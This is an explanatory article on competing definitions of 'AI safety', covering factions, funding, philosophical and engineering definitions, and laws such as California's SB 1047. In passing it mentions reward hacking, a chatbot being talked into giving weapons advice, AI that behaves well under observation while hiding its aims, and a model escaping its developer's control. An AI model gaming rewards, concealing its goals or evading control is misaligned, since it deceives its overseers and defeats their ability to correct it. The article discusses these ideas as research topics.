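# What counts as AI safety: disputes over the field's definition and its politics

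## The field, the movement and the people who argue about them

AI safety is a field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It is also a movement that presses governments and companies to act on the danger. The phrase was once used mostly by specialists. Politicians, companies and protesters now use it too, and they disagree about which harms it covers and who may speak for it. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term with "election integrity", because everyone claims to support both and what they mean depends on the speaker.

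One person audits the software a bank uses to decide on loans, checking whether it rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. Another campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people at nearly everything. Taken at face value, the term "AI safety" applies to both people's work, since both want AI to do less harm. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), covers accidents, misuse and loss of human control. That list plainly includes the campaigner's concern. The entry probably covers the auditor's too, but only through a looser phrase about "societal values".

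In practice, researchers often leave the auditor out. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that many researchers would accept a definition based on preventing harm but still treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal or as a different subject. They distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are applying, from the "operative" concept, which decides actual cases. Such a researcher's definition would include the auditor, but their workshop may well have no auditor among its speakers.

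The campaigner has a different problem. Superintelligence is exactly what many people think of when they hear "AI safety", but campaigning isn't research.

### A field and a movement

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" to mean any recognizably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject, whether or not it has its own university department. A movement is a set of people and groups trying to change what society does, and many fields, such as number theory, don't have one. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht explains that building a movement would require making the topic matter to a wide public, then organising that public into a constituency that puts pressure on policymakers.

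AI safety has both a field and a movement, and many of the same people belong to both. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked insiders how AI safety might prevent disaster. Their answers included technical solutions and a basic science of AI, which are jobs for a field, and sensible regulation, which requires campaigning. Writers also switch between the two words. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, has "movement" in the headline and "field" in the line below it.

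For years the movement was hard to see from outside. Its members took jobs at leading AI companies, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Some have since moved towards the methods of climate campaigners, and in March 2026 protesters rallied outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, a leading AI company.

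How broad a mass movement would be is an open question. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest, lists possible beginnings of a future AI safety movement. One is the anger over a case of biased software, in which Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, was arrested after a face-recognition system wrongly identified him. On this account, the loan auditor belongs to the movement, whether or not people in the field agree.

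Distinguishing the field from the movement matters when weighing evidence. A record of who paid for lobbying is evidence about the movement, but it doesn't show whether the field's research is any good. Similarly, counting research papers helps describe the field but reveals almost nothing about the lobbyists.

### The ideas in play

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to two thinkers who considered advanced AI in terms of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that safety work has to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and wipe out humanity.

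Yudkowsky did not start there. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, quotes a declaration from around 1998 in which Yudkowsky made reaching the "Singularity", a runaway leap in machine intelligence, as fast as possible the purpose of life for the time being. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to design a "Friendly AI", and never found an answer that seemed good enough. (Justen works for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, and says so at the top of the guide.)

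Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Much of its early technical agenda comes from a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper set out five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping a system from gaming the measure that rewards it ("reward hacking")
- supervising work that people cannot check in full
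- letting a system explore without doing damage
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those in its training

People can work on any of these problems without believing that AI threatens human extinction. For example, a warehouse robot has an alignment problem if it smashes crates because it is scored only on speed.

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. It builds partly on a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In the student magazine 34th Street's retelling (2026), Singer argues that anyone would ruin an expensive coat to save a child drowning in a pond, and should therefore give the same money to help a starving child on the other side of the world, who has an equal claim. EA's organisations grew out of philosophy circles in Oxford, according to Justen, and began with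 donations to help people in extreme poverty.

Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority, connects effective altruism (EA) to AI. If people not yet born matter, the loss from extinction includes their lives as well as those of everyone alive. Preventing extinction can then look like an even better use of money than saving a child today. By 2019, Justen writes, leading figures in EA considered rogue AI the most pressing existential threat of the next century. Poverty remains one of EA's core causes, though, and people can accept Singer's pond argument without accepting longtermism.

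The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch agrees with longtermism and EA that long-term risks should be taken seriously and that evidence should guide efforts to do good. But it finds both weak when people apply them to the social and political effects of AI, and complains that they attract "outsized resources".

AI ethics is research on the present social harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable power. It took shape in the mid-2010s, when systems already in use began doing visible damage. Justen points to 2016 research on racial bias in face recognition and criminal sentencing tools. *AI Safety* (2024) notes that the field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), became annual events in 2018. Timnit Gebru, perhaps the field's best-known figure, studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020.

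Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe AI safety and AI ethics as the two dominant camps of one broader field. They sorted the 93 researchers they surveyed into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research rather than the two camps, because some disciplines fit neither. The survey was open to anyone who considered their own work relevant. The technical researchers tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to put less value on studies with human subjects. Part of the distance between the camps may therefore come from disagreement over what counts as good evidence, rather than over extinction or bias.

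### Who is arguing

Journalists differ widely on how many factions there are in the dispute. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP news agency story, describes two camps and a cautious middle. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in American politics, including one called "AI Safety".

The people AFP calls "doomers", a mostly hostile label, are researchers and advocates worried about catastrophe. They include Yudkowsky and the eminent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio joined the public argument after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and in Justen's account they expanded the movement well beyond Yudkowsky's circle and the EA funders. The group is also divided over Anthropic. Some members see it as a careful company that might prevent a catastrophe, while others call it hypocritical for racing to build what it warns about.

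AFP's map leaves out AI ethics researchers, but Gage includes them as a faction with influence and no political spending. Many of them share the first group's distrust of unregulated AI and resent the attention that speculative dangers get while present harms continue.

Neither map includes a camp for safety engineers, though they have some claim to the word "safety". Safety engineering is the older discipline that studies how complicated systems fail and how to prevent accidents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that the idea of AI safety as a branch of it has been gaining acceptance. "AI safety" used to mean practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprint of a 2023 Washington Post guide.

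AI companies are on every side of the dispute. AFP puts Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among the "doomers", and OpenAI in the cautious middle with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Gage finds that AI money went to opposing sides in the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that wants binding rules for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a network that believes regulation benefits incumbents and China.

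That second network belongs to people who want faster AI development. Some of them adopted the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in late 2022. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen popularized milder versions, and the outlook now has considerable influence in the White House. Accelerationists warn that governments will abuse the power regulation gives them and that large companies will use safety rules to shut out small ones. They also object that slowing development would delay cures.

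Someone can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without being an accelerationist or opposing AI safety in every sense of the term. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been publicly sceptical of AI extinction scenarios since 2018. In the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he nonetheless promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", a distinction that leaves room to approve of AI safety while doubting AI doom.

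Populists on the left and right are the newest group to join the debate over AI safety. On 15 September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House, spoke on the same stage in Washington at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that both men attacked the power of the tech industry but disagreed about China. Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology altogether.

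Alliances like this one are also awkward within parties. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, a group with Tea Party roots that protests against data centres and says it is loyal to Trump. Sources familiar with the administration deny any alignment with the group, and critics on the right call it a front for the left.

Gage says the left-leaning populists object to who controls AI, rather than to the technology. This distinguishes them from the researchers worried about catastrophe, even where the two groups back the same bill. The populists would still object to a perfectly aligned system if a billionaire controlled it.

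### What hangs on the definition

The definition of AI safety affects who can get funding. For example, whether someone who audits AI lending systems can apply for safety funding depends on what the funder means by the term. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and planned a summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, pointed out that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI since 2016, by Justen's figures.

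The size of the "safety" side depends on how groups are labelled. Political committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms by early November. The tracker Gage uses counts $44.4 million of this as "pro-safety", a category that includes both Anthropic's allies and populists who want to make AI money a political liability. Gage objects that such labels hide the factions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline help determine which researchers count as its experts and take part in political discussion. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe, legislators who want advice on it will call Bengio rather than an auditor.

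People also disagree about which harms laws and companies' own rules should cover. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt with catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One AI researcher who criticised the bill wanted a narrower one about specific near-term harms. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the movement's idea of catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, and that these frameworks leave out anti-Black discrimination because it does not count as catastrophic enough.

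### Three disputed claims

In From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, Brian Chau, a commentator who opposed SB 1047, calls AI safety a movement that "has become nebulous on purpose". The charge of vagueness is easy to defend. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* also gives up on a precise definition, and compares the community to play-doh that keeps the shape of whoever held it last. But that comparison doesn't imply that anyone made the term vague deliberately. Chau's claim about intent would be stronger with testimony or documents in which insiders choose a vague term because it helps them, and weaker if there were signs that the meaning spread as newcomers brought their own concerns.

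Chau then supplies a definition: "The fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI." The first half is a version of a common charge, that AI safety is effective altruism (EA) under another name. The charge has some scholarly support from a study by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which found a close-knit community with roots in EA and longtermism. But William MacAskill, a founder of EA, treats the two as separate in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He gives the rise of the AI safety movement as one reason some people expect EA to fade away. The charge is more accurate the more AI safety work relies on people, money and guiding ideas from EA.

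People who agree on little else support the second half of Chau's definition, that AI safety serves political or commercial interests. Accelerationists accuse the "doomers" of acting as a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Many on the left call the alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps Big Tech sell it. Leigh Phillips, a writer on the left, replies in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the hype and the danger are both real.

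Defenders of AI safety make the same accusation against their critics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and traced much of that September's backlash to accounts with ties to the AI industry and to the White House, which had begun to attack effective altruism by name. Almost any rule about AI will make somebody richer, so showing who benefits proves little. The charge would be better supported if advocates changed their positions when their funders' interests changed, and it would be weakened if they held out for rules that cost their funders money.

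## Definitions proposed by philosophers, engineers and lawmakers

Many people have proposed definitions of "AI safety", and some are quite exact. The definitions conflict, partly because they serve different purposes. An engineer deciding whether a car may go on the road needs a different definition from a legislator deciding which disasters a company must answer for.

### Accidents and unintended behaviour

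In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. The designer has a task in mind, but the system does something harmful that nobody expected. They noted that people often called the work of reducing this risk "AI safety" in public discussions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by what goes wrong in the design. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way. Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Even with the right objective, poor training can cause harm, as when a cleaning robot trained in a factory uses the same harsh chemicals on an office carpet.

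This definition sets no minimum level of harm, so a broken vase counts. Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligence and worried that doing so led to imprecise speculation. Near the end of the paper, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as topics other people were working on. They praised that work but kept it separate from their own. However, they headed the list "Related Problems in Safety", so it's unclear whether they thought fairness lay outside safety or only outside the study of accidents.

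Suppose a bank's engineers want a model that predicts who will repay a loan, and the model turns down Black applicants who would have repaid. This is an accident under the 2016 definition because the harm is unintended and comes from the design or the training data, yet the 2016 paper lists fairness among the topics other people work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also tested the earlier paper's categories by matching three of its five problems with real cases and looking for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks neglect.

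The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, uses a similar definition. On its account, AI safety research looks for the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems and develops tools to make such behaviour less likely. CSET groups the problems under three headings:

- robustness, which means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings
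- assurance, which means that human operators can analyse and understand it
- specification, which means that its behaviour matches what the designer intended

CSET restricts the term "AI safety" to technical solutions. It considers operator training worthy of attention but treats it as a separate challenge, though teaching nurses when to distrust a diagnostic system might save as many patients as improving the system would.

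Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, also published by CSET, draw the boundary less strictly. They call AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and add that rival labels such as "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are no clearer. Their robustness category includes deliberate attacks, such as putting small stickers on a stop sign so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit. The attacker intends that result, so "unintended" has to mean unintended by the designer. This reading is broader than it might seem, because it also covers a chatbot that a terrorist talks into giving weapons advice.

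Some AI systems cause harm while behaving as intended. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists six ways AI does harm, three of them intentional, including "harm by design". If a government builds a system to track dissidents and it tracks them accurately, no accident has occurred, so an accident-based definition of AI safety excludes the work of people who try to prevent that harm.

### The Safety Conception

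Harding and Kirk-Giannini drop the requirement that the harm be an accident. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. It doesn't matter whether anyone intended the harm, how severe it is or whether it lies in the future. The field then includes work on hate speech and the electricity used in training, as well as bioterrorism and AI systems that seek power.

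Researchers who profess this wide concept, the two philosophers complain, often apply one of two narrower versions.

They use the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. As evidence, they cite definitions and mission statements. Wikipedia's article, for example, opens with a broad definition that covers accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned" with existential risk. An influential 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others defines the research as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

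These passages are weaker evidence than Harding and Kirk-Giannini need, since a field can emphasise one problem without excluding people who work on others. They also cite an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo that describes the motive for "AGI safety", meaning the safety of AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They treat "AGI safety" as another name for AI safety, though a reader could equally take it for a branch of the field. *Alignment and Safety, Part One* gives more direct support. Its author, a long-time member of the community, wrote in a 2021 thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI.

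The other narrow version is the Engineering Conception, the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that to differ from the Safety Conception, which shares the goal of preventing harm, this view must count research as AI safety only so far as it uses the methods of safety engineering. It would then exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

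Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering to choose between the three conceptions. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, given what people need it for, rather than what the term means at present. In their view, the concept should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and help to reduce the harms that AI causes.

The argument from explanation for the Safety Conception starts with the variety of work in the field. Some members write philosophy about power-seeking agents, and others write software that flags unusual inputs. According to the Safety Conception, they are united by trying to prevent harm from AI.

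The Catastrophic Conception does worse here, they argue, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Research on how to see inside a model, for example, can be used against both racist and murderous outputs. Language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training text contained both, and a concept that puts these two problems in different fields obscures their shared cause.

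They generalise from this, arguing that any narrower concept would break connections of this kind. Any wider one would admit research that has nothing to do with preventing harm, and it's hard to see what would then unite the field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities in their argument from harm reduction. The first ranks projects by how much AI harm they can be expected to prevent. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out useful projects and experts before considering their merits.

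They anticipate the objection that the unrestricted community would pay too little attention to catastrophe. They reply that if work on catastrophe really does prevent the most harm, that community will make it the top priority, though not automatically. They suspect it would not rank first.

The practical conclusions are that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophe should publish in the same places, funders should stop requiring research to have a link to catastrophe, and AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

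### Does a definition this wide still mark off a field?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that much research on AI and society falls outside AI safety, in reply to the worry that nearly all of it would count because nearly any criticism of AI alleges some harm. Some philosophers ask whether a company has any right to the power that AI gives it, which is a question about legitimacy. Others want people to receive explanations of decisions about them, even when withholding an explanation does no harm, because they think explanations are valuable in themselves. Work on compensating the victims of an AI system is meant to achieve justice, and work on using AI to improve democracy is meant to produce a benefit.

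This shows that the definition isn't trivial, but its boundary depends heavily on what counts as a harm. Many people would say that living under illegitimate power is itself a harm, which would bring research on legitimacy back within the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede something close to this in a footnote. They explain that AI safety takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. They add that the debate over whether fairness is measurable bears on whether fairness research fits their definition. That is awkward because research on bias was their main example of work that others wrongly leave out.

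The word "aims" also leaves the Safety Conception open to one of their own objections to the Catastrophic Conception, that it rewards framing. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report much the same experiments on present systems, and only the one with a paragraph about future catastrophe would count as AI safety. The Safety Conception also sorts projects by their aims, so if one team makes a medical model more reliable to protect patients and another makes the same improvement to sell more licences, only the first team is doing AI safety. Their definition is probably less open to gaming, since almost anyone can sincerely claim to want less harm, but it doesn't remove the problem.

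The comparison of the three communities is less persuasive than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the unrestricted community ranks its projects by expected harm prevented, and a community that did this would do well whatever its members called themselves. The comparison doesn't show that adopting a wide definition would produce such a community. A wide field might instead follow fashion, or divide its money evenly to avoid conflict. A narrow scope also isn't necessarily harmful, since few people think medicine suffers when a cancer charity rules out work on heart disease without considering its merits.

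They have better arguments that don't rely on the comparison. One is that people who study misinformation may know things that people who study deceptive AI need. Another is that a company can use a narrow definition to boast about safety while resisting rules on the harm its products do now.

Yudkowsky defends specialisation in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He says that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects that need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Both projects could still belong to one field, just as cardiology and oncology are both medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want more integration than this, and reject any sharp disciplinary boundary around existential risk, whatever its label. The two sides therefore disagree about how to divide the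 work, and agreeing on a name wouldn't settle that.

### Safety engineers and concept creep

Engineers used the word "safety" long before concerns about chatbots arose. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) take the engineers' meaning as a baseline and describe how far the word has moved from it.

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The concept later expanded to include milder cases, such as a single unkind act or an unintentional one, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also expanded to new kinds of cases, such as bullying among adults at work and bullying online, which he calls horizontal creep.

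Under Fearnley and Habli's baseline definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic systems and for cars use the word in this sense. The harms are mostly physical, but severe psychological injury such as trauma also counts. The word "unacceptable" is needed because no complicated machine is free of risk, so somebody has to judge how much is tolerable for a given use.

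They find horizontal creep in two areas, systemic injustice and existential risk. The first covers harms such as hiring software that discriminates or propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for instance, put bias and disruption to labour markets under societal harms, a category it listed alongside misuse and loss of control.

Vertical creep has lowered the threshold for harm to health, which now includes low mood, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli cite proposals to add a "mental health" test to safety assessments of language models, as well as the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm.

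They attribute the creep mainly to changes in technology. A nuclear plant's control system couldn't form a relationship with a lonely teenager, so nobody needed a concept of safety that covered that. They also allow that political actors sometimes stretch a concept to make an issue look more serious, which is relevant to whether anyone made the term vague deliberately.

The paper's account of how the meaning of safety changed depends on where it starts. Fearnley and Habli compare the engineers' concept with recent statements about AI, and they acknowledge that this mixes change over time with the difference between safety in general and AI safety. If they had started from the usage that the 2021 thesis describes, existential risk would have been the original meaning, and pedestrian crashes would have been added later.

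Describing extinction as a new kind of harm is also odd, because a concept of harm that covers one death should cover eight billion. Defenders of this description answer that existential risk also includes humanity's loss of control over its own future. That is fair, but loss of control is only part of what people fear.

They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. Among the benefits, they expect assessors to consider a fuller range of harms, notice how those harms interact, and produce better "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "safe" can mean several things, its writer has to state which harms it covers and for whom.

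A broad definition of AI safety has drawbacks, including quarrels within the field and too many goals under one term. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and layoffs. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which a company presents an improvement in a model's general abilities as an improvement in its safety. This is easier to do when "safety" covers every good quality a model might have.

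Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli takes "use" to mean that safety depends on the setting as well as the system, so the same diagnostic model may be safe in a well-staffed hospital and unsafe where overworked doctors accept whatever it suggests. "Caused" includes indirect influence, such as advice that a clinician follows. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and Habli treats whether a risk is acceptable as a social question that the people exposed to it should help answer.

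Habli appears to have become more cautious about which harms AI safety should cover. In a draft of the same paper, Habli (2024) wrote that AI safety should consider diverse harms "from social bias to physical accidents", which would make it an inclusive concept to which everyone could contribute. The published version omits that passage. In it, Habli calls discrimination and threats to democracy serious whether they belong to AI safety or to the broader subject of responsible AI, and wants safety engineers to take them into account where they are causally relevant. Habli also writes that safety engineers' methods help to control physical and psychological harm.

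*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven others, 2025) proposes extending safety to psychological harms but not to systemic ones, because systemic harms present "intractable practical challenges" for the methods that safety engineers have. An engineer can estimate how often a car will fail to detect a pedestrian, but has no comparable procedure for estimating how much a recommendation algorithm erodes trust in elections. This is a good reason for engineers not to promise what they can't deliver, but a weaker reason for everyone else to stop using the word "safety" for systemic harms.

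### Safety and security

Engineers also distinguish safety from security. Habli classes unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. Lin, Sun and Shroff use this distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

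Their first example is sending a message. Noise on the line may garble the message by accident, and the sender can guard against that with a checksum, a short number that the receiver recalculates from the message. A checksum doesn't protect against an enemy, who can change the message and compute a new number to match, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key. Similarly, for a self-driving car, coping with a sudden downpour is a safety problem, while resisting a hacker who fakes the GPS signal is a security problem.

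The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but it concerns only the cause of a harm and hardly limits the harm's kind or size. Lin and colleagues count both biased medical systems and existential risk from AI with the wrong goals as safety problems. Their view of bias is therefore closer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's than to Habli's, even though they share Habli's rule about intent.

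Misuse fits the scheme badly. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it explains. The person's malicious intent suggests a security problem, but they have only asked a question, not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues place the deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, and keeping chatbots from giving inherently harmful instructions under safety. Both placements are reasonable, and the same conversation can fall under either.

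Bengio and others prepared the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* with the British government's support. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the report's concept of safety does include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It keeps "security" for protecting the AI system itself against interference, such as a leak of its source code. By these definitions, the nerve-agent conversation is plainly a safety matter, while stealing the chatbot is a security matter. Lin and colleagues accept that a broad usage suits public debate and high-level policy, but they think research and regulation now need more precision.

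### Definitions in law and policy

Politicians have used rival definitions of AI safety. In October 2022 the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which was guidance rather than law, proposed five protections for the American public. It listed the right to "safe and effective systems" and protection from algorithmic discrimination under separate headings.

The details blur them. According to the White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, which expands on the safety principle, developers should look for risks to "people's rights, opportunities, or access". Its examples of the problem include:

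- a hospital model for predicting sepsis that performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms
- automated moderation that silenced Black people who quoted racist messages in order to criticise them
- a tracking device for lost belongings that stalkers used to follow their victims
- cameras in delivery vans that cost drivers a bonus by penalising them when other cars cut in

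A safety engineer would readily recognise the sepsis model as a safety problem. The lost bonus is further from safety engineering's usual concerns, and the moderation case would fit just as well under discrimination. Stalking is deliberate misuse, so Habli would call it a security event.

SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, drew a much tighter circle. Fortune (2024) reported that developers of powerful models would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, with precautions such as a way to shut the technology off. The bill's term was "critical harm", which a model had to cause or "materially enable". It covered:

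- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted without supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

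According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any "AI safety incident", meaning an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under that definition, a lending model that turned away thousands of creditworthy Black families would not have caused a safety incident.

Part of the drafting concerned how much the AI had to contribute to a harm. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version of SB 1047 that counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The idea is that a harm shouldn't count if the model only repeated information available in a library. SB 53, a later Californian law, has a similar limit. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", in the text that FindLaw publishes, excludes information that is already public in much the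 same form. The definition also includes a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, which SB 1047 did not list separately. A New York law on the largest models, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, sets the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the Blueprint with SB 1047 and concluded that they "fundamentally disagree on the definition of safety". A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. The White House's examples of unsafe technology include an app that makes fake nude pictures of real women, which falls far short of a critical harm under SB 1047. Conversely, a developer could consult communities and test for errors, as the Blueprint recommends, and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

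Wang traces the Blueprint to conventional safety science and SB 1047 to fears of existential risk, but both claims need some correction. The Blueprint goes well beyond injury and damage, the concerns of conventional safety science. SB 1047's threshold of $500 million in damage is far below human extinction. A cyberattack that shut down a region's power grid for a few days might reach that threshold without killing anyone.

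Wang also argues that people keep using the term "AI safety" despite disagreeing about its meaning because it works as a "boundary object", something that lets different communities cooperate on a loose common understanding without settling a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the heading of safe and trustworthy AI. People who would never agree on a definition can all support an order like that. Wang doesn't claim that anyone planned this.

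### Six projects, four definitions

The table applies four of these definitions to six projects. "AI that hides its aims" means research on models that behave well under observation while pursuing a different goal. AI welfare research studies whether AI systems could have interests or suffer. The SB 1047 column shows whether a project is directed against one of the bill's critical harms, because the bill did not define a field.

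| Project | Accidents (Amodei and colleagues) | Safety Conception (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Freedom from unacceptable risk (Habli) | Critical harms (SB 1047) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-bias audit | Yes by the wording, but fairness is on the list of separate topics | Yes | Doubtful: may belong to responsible AI instead | No |
| Pedestrian detection in cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: one crash is far too small |
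| Test of whether a chatbot helps with pathogens | No: abuse is on the list of separate topics | Yes | No: malicious harm is a security matter | Yes |
| Research on AI that hides its aims | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI could injure people | Yes, if it could lead to harm on the bill's scale |
| Campaign to ban superintelligence | No: it isn't technical research | No: it isn't research | The aim fits, though Habli dislikes the focus on existential threats | The harm fits, but the bill regulated developers and banned nothing |
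| AI welfare research | No | Yes by the precise wording, no by the short one | No: the harm isn't to people, property or the environment | No |

Only the research on AI that hides its aims gets a yes in every column, though two of those answers are conditional. It meets the engineers' definition because the behaviour is unintended, and the legislators' definition because the results could be disastrous. A few years ago, many people would have called it the most speculative of the six projects.

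Pedestrian detection, the most traditional safety work on the list, fits the first three definitions more clearly. It fails the last, from California's bill, only because of size.

Whether the pathogen test counts as safety work depends on how a definition treats intent. Amodei and colleagues and Habli both treat deliberate abuse separately, while SB 1047 puts biological weapons at the top of its list. The disagreement is partly administrative, since Habli considers malicious harm no less serious. It still matters to a laboratory that has to decide whether its safety team or its security team runs the test.

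Whether the loan audit counts as AI safety depends on which kinds of harm the definition covers. Those who would include it can cite the wording of the 2016 definition, and those who would exclude it, the same paper's list of separate topics. Only Harding and Kirk-Giannini, among those in the table, include it without hesitation.

The campaign is hard to classify because the definitions don't all define the same thing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, so a campaign doesn't count, however much harm it might prevent, although a study of whether a ban would work could. Habli defines a condition of the world, which anyone can try to bring about, including a protester. People who call the campaigner "part of AI safety" may be talking about a movement, while people who deny it are talking about a field.

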